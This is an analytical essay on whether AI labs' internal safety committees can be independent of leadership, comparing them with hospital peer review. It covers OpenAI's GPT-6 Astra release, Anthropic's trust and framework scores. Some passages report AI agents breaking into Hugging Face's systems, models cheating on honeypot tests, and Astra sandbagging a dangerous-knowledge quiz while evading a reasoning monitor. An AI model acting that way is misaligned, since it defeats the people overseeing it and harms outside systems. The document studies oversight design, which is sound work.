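# Can internal safety committees at AI labs be independent of leadership?

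## What would make a safety committee independent, and why compare it with hospital peer review?

A safety committee at an AI lab is a standing group of staff or board members that reviews the risks of the lab's models and advises or decides on them. It applies the lab's safety framework, the published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Few people outside a lab have the access or knowledge to judge whether a new model is safe enough to train further or release.

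Many of these committees are insider-staffed, meaning their members work for the company whose models they review. Leadership (the chief executive and the executives who report to them) often sets those members' pay and decides much of what they see. A committee is meaningfully independent if it can reach a finding that leaders do not want, make it binding or known, and suffer no penalty for it. A committee can be expert and honest without being independent in this sense. A long run of approvals does not show whether a committee is independent, because leadership may control it or it may have reviewed only safe models.

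Hospitals have had a similar arrangement, called peer review, for decades. Doctors evaluate the care or conduct of other doctors, usually at the same hospital, and their findings can end a colleague's career there.

### What a committee decides: the release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the higher of the two danger thresholds in its safety framework. A model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's rules call for safeguards before release at the lower level, "High", and also during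 development at the Critical level.

The company therefore had two things to judge. One was the level itself, on which the evidence was fairly clear. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports results from "honeypot" tests, which give a model the chance to cheat on a very hard task by breaking into the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had a particular reason to run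 them, because AI agents working on one of its hacking evaluations had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

However, when testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a quiz on dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Astra's predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably if the model attempted it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did not have time to finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

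There is no formula for turning results like these into a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which the public card summarizes. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, drew on that report in making its recommendation, and leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

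A safety committee can ask for measures other than stopping a release, including any of those OpenAI took with Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, delayed parts of the model's development, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. "Stopping a release" here means holding it back until someone has dealt with the problem.

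### Three kinds of body

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a staff advisory group, made up of company leaders from several functions, according to OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, it explained that the group can recommend approving a deployment, doing more evaluation or strengthening protections. Leadership can approve or reject that advice. People in such a group know the models well and can ask the colleague who ran a test, but they work for the executives who want to ship the product.

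A board committee formally sits above leadership. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has four members under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Fortune (2025) reported that it has the authority to halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. The chief executive answers to the board, so a director risks less than an employee does by disagreeing with leadership. But directors usually have other jobs, and they see the evidence in papers and presentations that other people prepared.

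Another kind of body sits outside the company and holds power over its board. Strictly, it is not a safety committee, because its job is not to review models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-known example. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success, and who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic announced when Vas Narasimhan joined the board that Trust-appointed directors now form a majority. The trustees can change who makes the final decision on releases, but they can influence any single release only through their advice and the judgement of the directors they picked.

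### Five tests of independence

The word "independent" covers several different things, and a committee can have some of them without the others. Five questions separate them.

- Who appoints, pays and removes the members? A member whose bonus or next job depends on an executive has a reason to please that executive. Arrangements vary a good deal. At Anthropic's trust, for instance, the sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company, as Anthropic puts it, so the company has a voice in the choice but not the final say.
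- What can the members see? At one end is a slide with the conclusions on it. At the other are the raw results, the people who produced them, and the right to order a test that nobody in the company had planned.
- What can they decide? They may only advise, or they may be able to delay or forbid. It matters too who can overrule them, and whether that person has to give reasons.
- Can they dissent safely? This covers the member who votes against a release and also the engineer who brings the bad news to the committee in the first place.
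- Do outsiders learn the result? Overruling a committee in private costs leadership little. Even basic facts can be missing: *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI's updated framework did not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's board committee shows how a committee can have real power to decide while relying on management for information. When the company gave the committee its current role, The Decoder reported that it could, along with the full board, delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The same report said that senior management would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. Suppose management had shown the committee Astra's refusal rate and honeypot results but left out the results on hidden underperformance. Nobody would have lied, but the committee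 would have had no reason to delay the release. OpenAI published both sets of results, so this example illustrates a weakness in the structure and doesn't accuse anyone of withholding them. A committee that could question any employee and commission its own tests would have the same power to delay a release and a much better idea of when to use it.

The Safety Advisory Group has roughly the opposite profile. Its members are close to the evidence, but leadership can turn them down.

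Reviewers who are shown all the evidence can still be misled by unintentional errors in it. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, after finding that it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. The error had nothing to do with hacking. Reviewers who cannot rerun a test will seldom find such a mistake, even if they can vote freely.

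### Where a warning gets lost

A small calculation helps to show why the answers matter together. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a lab has built a model with a problem so serious that it should not be released. For the committee to stop it, four things have to happen in turn. The problem has to reach the committee (a chance of 0.5). The members have to judge it correctly (0.8). They have to vote to stop the release, which is a separate matter from knowing that they should (0.7). And the decision has to hold when leadership pushes back (0.9). Each figure is the chance of that step going well if the earlier ones did, so the overall chance is their product:

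0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252

The committee stops about 25% of the releases it should stop, even though its members are usually right, usually brave and seldom overruled.

| Step | Chance (invented) | Releases stopped if this chance rises by 0.1 | Releases stopped if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem reaches the committee | 0.5 | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| The members judge it correctly | 0.8 | 28.4% | 31.5% |
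| They vote to stop | 0.7 | 28.8% | 36.0% |
| The decision holds | 0.9 | 28.0% | 28.0% |

Getting problems to the committee is the step most worth improving because it is the weakest. Adding 0.1 to any one step's chance of success raises the total by 0.1 times the product of the other three chances, and that product is largest for the weakest step. An unbreakable veto would raise the total only from 25% to 28%, while a guarantee that every serious problem reached the committee would raise it to 50%. If the other three steps were perfect but problems reached the committee no more often than they do now, half the bad releases would still go out.

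Two more invented committees have the same judgement and nerve as before. The first has a veto that nobody can override, but it hears of only 30% of serious problems and stops about 17% of bad releases. The second only gives advice, which leadership follows 60% of the time, but it hears of 90% of serious problems and stops about 30% of bad releases.

Different numbers would change which step most needs fixing. At a lab whose leadership ignored most of its committee's votes, it would be the last step. The steps also affect one another, which a simple product doesn't capture. Members who expect to lose will vote to stop less often, and staff who have seen a warning have no effect may not bring the next one. A large gain in one step may also be easier to achieve than a small gain in another. Finally, the calculation covers only models that should be stopped, so a committee that blocked everything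 would score very well despite being useless. A fair assessment also needs to count the harmless releases that the committee holds up.

The five tests apply to different steps in a committee's work. The first step, learning of a problem, depends on what members can see and whether staff can speak up safely. Appointment and pay influence how members judge and vote. Formal powers determine whether a decision holds, and publicity also helps it hold because leaders who overrule a published finding have to defend themselves.

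### From a flagged case to a limit on clinical privileges

A doctor needs a hospital's permission, called clinical privileges, to treat patients there. Privileges usually name the kinds of procedure they cover. Peer review helps the hospital decide whether to grant, continue, limit or withdraw them.

In the United States, much of the procedure follows the rules of the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits hospitals. It requires a routine check and a closer one. The routine check, called "ongoing professional practice evaluation", covers every doctor with clinical privileges, and hospitals must carry it out more than once a year, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* describes its purpose as finding trends in a doctor's work early enough to act on them. Hospitals must use the results when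 deciding whether to continue, limit or revoke clinical privileges, according to Joint Commission slides (2024).

Every doctor who receives a new clinical privilege must go through the closer check, called a "focused" evaluation. Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for certification, experience or reputation. A hospital can also start a focused evaluation when doubts arise about a doctor who already works there. Stanford Health Care's policy, for example, provides for one when the routine check or some other process raises a question about a doctor's ability to give safe care. Each hospital must also specify in advance when someone from outside has to do the monitoring.

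The Joint Commission kept these duties when it cut its hospital requirements from 1,551 to 774, a count given by its own Karen Vargas in *Joint Commission Update 2026* (2026). The version in force since January 2026 still requires both evaluations, as Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) confirms. It also still requires a process for investigating concerns about a doctor, and a fair hearing and appeal for any doctor who faces an adverse decision.

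*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes how a case moves through a children's hospital at Stanford with about 360 beds. The case may begin with an incident report, a patient's complaint, a serious safety event or something on a preset list of triggers. One of twelve specialty committees reviews it for faults in the hospital's systems. If the case raises doubts about one doctor's competence, the committee refers that part to a separate process.

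Senior people then decide whether to hold a review. They include the doctor's own chief or chair, the chief medical officer, the chief quality officer and the elected president of the medical staff. If they go ahead, they assemble a temporary committee of medical staff leaders and experts in the doctor's field. The committee meets at least three times, to go through the concerns in detail, hear the doctor's side, and decide what action to take. Some of its members then discuss the recommendations with the doctor. If the outcome is to reduce, suspend or revoke clinical privileges, the doctor can ask for the hearing and appeal that the accreditation rules guarantee.

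Few cases lead to a hospital review of the doctor. Between 2016 and 2019 the specialty committees reviewed an average of 207 cases a year, while the hospital held two to four reviews of a doctor's competence and about seven of a doctor's behaviour. That is roughly 10 in 217, or 5% (the paper gives 0.5%, an arithmetic error). Sandborg and colleagues take this low share as a sign that most errors come from systems, and they designed the process to treat errors that way. But the share would also be low if chiefs were quietly settling awkward cases before anyone convened a committee. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations from the counts alone, and they face the same problem when interpreting a lab's unbroken run of approvals.

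Hospitals do not always follow the rules. On Vargas's list of the ten medical staff failings that Joint Commission inspectors cited most often in 2025, five concerned the routine or the focused evaluation. Some hospitals had no clear procedure for the routine evaluation. Others relied on a department chief's opinion where they should have had data.

### What the comparison can teach, and its limits

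Hospital peer review and a lab's safety committee face similar obstacles to independence. The reviewers are experts who work alongside the people they review. A doctor who loses clinical privileges may lose the ability to earn a living. Replacing insiders with outsiders is hard because a useful reviewer needs specialised knowledge and some familiarity with local conditions. *Review by Peers* (2010), from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, defines a peer as someone with relevant clinical experience in a similar setting. In a small specialty, such people are often colleagues, friends or competitors. Finding independent reviewers is even harder for AI labs, because the outsiders who understand a frontier model best tend to work for a rival.

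Hospitals also have decades of data, which labs lack. The most striking results come from California's prisons. An expert witness for the state conceded that the prison system used to hire any doctor with "a license, a pulse, and a pair of shoes". In 2006 a court-appointed receiver took over its medical care. *A case for revisiting peer review* (Hill, Martelli and Kuo, 2018) compares the dates of the reforms with the death rate. Deaths from natural causes, adjusted for age, fell 23%, from 138.7 per 100,000 prisoners a year in 1998–2006 to 106.4 in 2007–2009. The fall came after the prisons began testing doctors' competence, reviewing their work and replacing the worst of them, but before the broader improvements in care took effect.

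This is one unusual system, and peer review coincided with the replacement of bad doctors, so the timing cannot separate their effects. Hill had also chaired the committee that oversaw the peer review, although he writes that at the time he criticized the emphasis on individual blame. The most important detail for independence may be that a federal court backed the reviewers, so they did not need the goodwill of the managers who had hired the bad doctors.

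A 2009 literature search for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care found little empirical evidence that peer review improves clinical practice. Many of the studies relied on doctors' own reports that they had improved.

Hospitals and AI labs also differ in ways that limit the comparison. Hospital reviewers mostly judge one doctor's past care, when the outcome is known and the records exist. A lab's safety committee judges a product its employer wants to sell, and must assess harms that have not happened and may never happen. A hospital can lose a surgeon and continue much as before, but a lab that holds back its main model may lose customers and investors. Hospital reviewers therefore face pressure largely from colleagues, while lab reviewers can face it from the leaders of the company that pays them.

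Hospital committees also have more cases to review than a lab committee would. The Stanford hospital's committees see about 200 a year, enough to measure how often two people reviewing the same case independently agree. A lab makes a few major releases a year, each different from the last, and may have only weeks to decide on each one.

The usual hospital remedy for conflicts of interest, having the reviewer stand aside, would also work badly in an AI lab. Under the Australian guide, reviewers should stand aside if they could gain, or appear to gain, a material, commercial or professional benefit from a review or its outcome. A hospital can usually find another cardiologist, but in a lab whose employees hold shares in the company, the rule would disqualify nearly everyone on staff.

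We can therefore learn a good deal from hospitals about how experts behave when they judge colleagues and which protections change that behaviour, but much less about whether a committee can predict the harm a new model will do.

### Leniency and punishment

Hospital peer review can go wrong in two opposite ways, and both have counterparts in a lab.

Hospital and AI lab committees can both be lenient towards valued insiders. Under the Stanford hospital's old system, Sandborg and colleagues write, reviewers were reluctant to attribute an error to a colleague in their own specialty, probably because they had to go on working together. When several specialties had shared a case, each blamed the others. An AI lab faces a similar problem when a staff committee reviews the company's flagship model. The members know and respect the people who built it, the launch date is close, and the evidence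 is mixed, as it was for Astra. Even if nobody threatens them, they can end up being lenient by repeatedly giving colleagues they trust the benefit of the doubt.

The other failure is the punishment of critics. Doctors call a review "sham peer review" when someone starts or steers it for a purpose other than the quality of care, such as removing a critic or a competitor. A lab has no clinical privileges to take away, but an employee who reports an unwelcome finding can lose a role, access to the models or a job, with poor performance as the official reason. This also discourages others from reporting problems. In the calculation above, leniency weakens the committee's judgement and its vote, while punishment keeps the problem from reaching the committee.

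Giving reviewers more power and secrecy may make it easier for them to act against a popular surgeon, but also easier to ruin an unpopular one. American law gives hospital reviewers immunity from some lawsuits and a privilege that keeps their records out of court. These protections are meant to make reviewers more candid, but they can also make it harder for a doctor to prove that a review was a sham.

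## Who sits on AI labs' safety committees, and who can overrule them?

Of six leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI), only OpenAI has described both a standing staff group that advises on releases and a board committee that can stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make release decisions, and a trust chooses most of the directors who oversee the two of them. The other four companies have published little about anyone who could overrule leadership.

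### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out its rules for release decisions. Staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. The group then advises leadership, which can also decide without the group's participation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve companies' rules, quotes the provision that allows this.

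The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision and require reports from leadership. If the directors disagree with leadership, the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

Suppose the advisory group recommended delaying a model's release by a month because a safeguard had failed, but leadership wanted to release it on time. The group could not block the release, and the committee could do so only if its members learned of the disagreement from leadership's briefing, a report they had requested or staff.

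In May 2026 OpenAI added another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release.

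This division could matter in court because California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, and OpenAI has designated the May 2026 document as that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation. It is therefore uncertain whether the state could fine OpenAI for bypassing its advisory group.

The committee may also have a smaller role in writing the rules than OpenAI once planned. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the May 2026 document, OpenAI's legal department runs the update process and presents material updates to the committee "for oversight". That wording leaves open whether the committee can refuse a change.

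The Preparedness Framework is out of date. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the text predates the company's present structure and omits the committee's power to halt a release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But it was still using the old version on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which carries out this work, in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

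### The Safety and Security Committee before the restructuring

When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman led it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Carrier Management, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. He therefore helped judge the safety of his own company's products and then received the committee's advice as a director.

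The timing also drew attention. Less than ten days earlier, according to Fortune (2024), OpenAI had dissolved its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company was also starting to train its next frontier model.

Zico Kolter joined the board and the committee that August (OpenAI, 2024). On 16 September, after the committee finished a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, OpenAI made it an "independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair. D'Angelo and Seligman remained members alongside Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Altman and Taylor were no longer members. The change also gave the committee its power to delay a release.

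Altman's departure from the committee removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Its members still depended on leadership for briefings on major releases, but OpenAI also promised them regular contact with its safety and security teams.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, objected to the loss of that oversight. OpenAI then agreed to a different plan. Under it, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter.

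The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains the conditions under which the state agreed not to object. Several of them concern the committee:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
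- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not be a director of the company. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information that company directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors and the committee may consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.
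- The company must provide the staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Independent directors must form a majority of the company's board, which itself judges who counts as independent.

Delaware obtained largely the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

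The committee's power to stop a model that meets OpenAI's thresholds is valuable because the thresholds cover only the dangers somebody thought to measure. For example, a model might score below every danger level but have begun to hide its reasoning from the monitors. A committee confined to the thresholds would have to let that model through, but this one can ask for the monitoring to be fixed first.

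The rule against considering shareholders' interests is harder to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability or greater, benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals to achieve this, and approve a release for that reason. An outsider would struggle to tell this reasoning from a commercial motive, because both lead to the same vote.

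Kolter told Fortune that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. If so, their main effect was to make that authority harder to take away. Before October 2025, OpenAI could have changed the committee's role without telling anyone outside the company, but it now has to give California advance notice of any material change.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation says he became a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the condition for a second nonprofit-only director. If all four earlier members have stayed, the committee now has five members.

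### Who could overrule OpenAI's board committee?

On paper, OpenAI's leadership cannot overrule the committee, and the contract is meant to bind the company's board as well. The nonprofit's full board can probably overrule it, because that board set out the committee's powers in a resolution of 15 September 2024. Under the California agreement, the Attorney General would receive notice if the board changed those powers but has no explicit veto. The state has some leverage because disputes under the agreement go to a San Francisco court and neither side can end the agreement alone.

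The agreement names Kolter as the first chair but has no rules for choosing his successor, the committee's other members or the nonprofit's directors. This makes the directors important, and nearly all of them also serve on the company's board. In August 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director without a vote on that board, according to Inside Philanthropy.

Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but others can also remove them, as Not For Private Gain noted soon after the restructuring. A company director who sided with the committee could therefore lose the seat against the nonprofit's wishes.

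The scope of the approval right is also uncertain. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published the 2024 resolution or explained what it counts as a decision about "safety and security". Releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but it is less obvious whether the committee must approve resuming testing after a security failure or letting staff use an unreleased model. Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a release to be delayed, so at least its power over releases is not just theoretical.

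The committee may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit has hired people for grant-making and general operations. Under the California agreement it could insist on its own analysts, and if the company refused, the nonprofit's board would decide.

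Little is publicly known about another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote to all three because they "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", but did not explain who sits on the council or what it can decide. Neither the California agreement nor OpenAI's May 2026 account of who proposes and reviews changes to its rules mentions the council. The nonprofit's board has a Mission & Strategy Committee, whose members meet California's Attorney General, but nothing published links it to the council. The council may have real influence, but outsiders cannot count it as a check on leadership while its powers and members are unpublished.

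### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under version 2.2 (May 2025) of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff send reports on a model's abilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two then share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer's duties include approving training and release decisions and making sure the policy has enough resources. Anthropic has no standing group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

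Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge them. Many industries separate these roles. In a bank, for example, the people who approve loans do not also check whether the bank is lending too much. An officer whose approval the company needs could in principle block a release, but in practice this would depend on whether the officer could refuse the chief executive without losing the job.

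The board sits above these two. It approves changes to the policy and receives the reports on each model, but the policy does not give it a dedicated risk committee. Before a release goes ahead, the trust's trustees receive the decision, the safeguards report it was based on, and the feedback from inside and outside the company.

The trust's main power, however, is over the board. If trustees thought that leadership was ignoring serious warnings, they could replace directors with others who would take a firmer line, and the new board could overrule or replace the chief executive. This makes the trust a potentially strong check on a pattern of bad decisions, but a slow one on any single release. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can stop a particular model but does not choose the company's directors.

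Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3 in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished their scoring, so their account of who decides applies to the older version. They note that version 3 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. This change affects reviewers even if everyone keeps the same role. Without a rule that requires a pause, a reviewer has to persuade leadership that the benefits of stopping outweigh the downsides, rather than only show that the model has met the condition for a pause.

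### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks of the other four companies, as they stood before February 2026, give much less detail.

Google DeepMind says "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to its framework. It does not name these bodies or explain whether they make decisions or only advise. Its internal process may be strict, but the framework does not identify who would have to approve the release of a dangerous model or who could object.

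Meta's framework is clearer about how and on what basis the company makes release decisions. It mentions a specific leadership team and reviews involving leaders from several disciplines. But it doesn't explicitly assign anyone to challenge those leaders, and it includes no commitment to internal audit.

Microsoft assigns responsibility for risk to designated senior executives, and its framework is subject to the company's ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit. Internal auditors can be useful because they check other departments' work, but Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft's auditors examine the risks themselves or only whether staff followed the procedure. An auditor who checks only procedure could confirm that a committee had met and signed the right form without asking whether its decision made sense. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible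 AI Officer, whose duties the framework does not clearly define.

The August 2025 framework of xAI, which makes the Grok models, gives a reviewer little basis for stopping a release. Its release rules are vague, and it sets up no structured reporting to senior management or the board. The company commits to reviewing its own compliance but not to an independent audit. If it judges a risk "material and unjustifiable", it "may" shut down the system concerned.

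Smaller developers have been more specific. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, names the four posts on its Frontier AI Governance Board: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. A company can evidently publish who decides without revealing commercial secrets. But a company with less capable models risks less by making such promises, because it may never have to hold back an important product to keep them.

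### Scores for twelve companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

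The median score was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which covers decision-making, audit and oversight. A company that adopted the best governance provisions found among the twelve would have scored 75%, so most of the missing protections already exist in some company's rules.

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Independent challenge | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
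| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% or less | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 10% or less | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Amazon, Cohere and Magic | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 7% to 21% |

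Only OpenAI and Naver scored well for a board risk committee, and no company scored above 50% for internal audit or for independent challenge. OpenAI earned 50% for independent challenge through its Safety Advisory Group, but lost marks because leadership can act without the group.

The overall governance score is a poor guide to independence. Anthropic came first despite scoring lower than OpenAI on both board oversight and challenge, because it did well on criteria such as protecting staff who report breaches and sharing information with governments. None of the criteria focuses on who appoints, pays and removes the reviewers, so a company could score highly even if every committee member's career depended on the chief executive.

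The study also scores documents, not conduct. A company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or may break its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. The method also leaves out powers recorded elsewhere. OpenAI's score does not reflect the committee's authority under the California agreement, because the Preparedness Framework never mentions it. Scoring involves judgement too, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

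Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and all twelve scored 0%. OpenAI has since begun a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, includes protocols for publication and for resolving disputes. These assessors could give a safety committee evidence that leadership did not prepare, but they do not vote on releases.

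### The committees against the five tests

In the table below, "not disclosed" means that the information is not in the framework or agreement described above. The entries for Anthropic's officer are based on version 2.2 of its policy.

| Body | Who appoints, pays and removes members? | What can they see? | What can they decide? | Can they or staff dissent safely? | Do outsiders learn the result? |
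|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Members are company leaders; the framework does not name them | Reports on abilities and safeguards, and other relevant material | Advises; leadership can reject its advice or act without it | Whistleblower policy, but no promise against retaliation | OpenAI promises its reasons for major releases |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the nonprofit's board; how it chooses members is not disclosed | Briefings and any reports it requires; the chair observes the company's board | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Chair may not be a company director; rules on removal not disclosed | No duty to publish decisions in the California agreement |
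| OpenAI: Mission Advisory Council | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Executive inside the company | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Approves training and release, with the chief executive | Staff can report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation | Public summaries; full reports go to the board and the trust |
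| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees choose new ones, in consultation with the company | Reports, feedback and the decision before release | Elects and removes directors; only advises on releases | Designed to have no financial interest in the company's success | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind: "governance bodies" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Review changes to the framework; power over releases not disclosed | No promise against retaliation | Aims to tell governments about serious risks; no promise to publish results |
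| Meta: leadership team | Not disclosed | Risk assessments, with input from several disciplines | Release decisions follow a set procedure; no separate body to challenge them | No promise against retaliation | Promises documentation for its models |
| Microsoft: designated executives | Senior executives; appointment not disclosed | Evaluations and risk classifications | Manage risk, subject to internal audit | Anonymous channels, with protection from retaliation | Promises to publish evaluations and risk classifications |
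| xAI: no committee described | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who go to government | Promises to publish results, but released Grok 4 without them |

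## Do hospital reviewers judge colleagues accurately and act on what they find?

A committee could pass all five tests of independence and still fail because its members misjudge the evidence or fail to act on a correct finding. Researchers have studied both problems in hospitals. Two doctors who read the same case separately often disagree about whether the care was at fault, even when neither has ties to the doctor under review. When reviewers find poor care, hospitals have often responded with a private conversation that left no record.

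### Measuring agreement

Researchers can rarely check a reviewer's verdict against the truth, so they measure reliability, which is how much reviewers of the same case agree beyond what chance would produce. Even highly reliable reviewers may all make the same mistake, but low reliability means that many verdicts are wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same care cannot both be correct.

The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose that two reviewers read the same 100 records, with these invented results:

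| | Reviewer B: poor care | Reviewer B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: poor care | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Reviewer A: acceptable | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 64 records. But each of them finds poor care in 40% of cases, and two people guessing at that rate would both say "poor" 16 times (0.4 × 0.4) and both say "acceptable" 36 times (0.6 × 0.6). They would agree on 52 records without reading any of them. The kappa statistic measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers cover:

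kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when problems are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged a random 5% of cases would agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

### How far doctors agree

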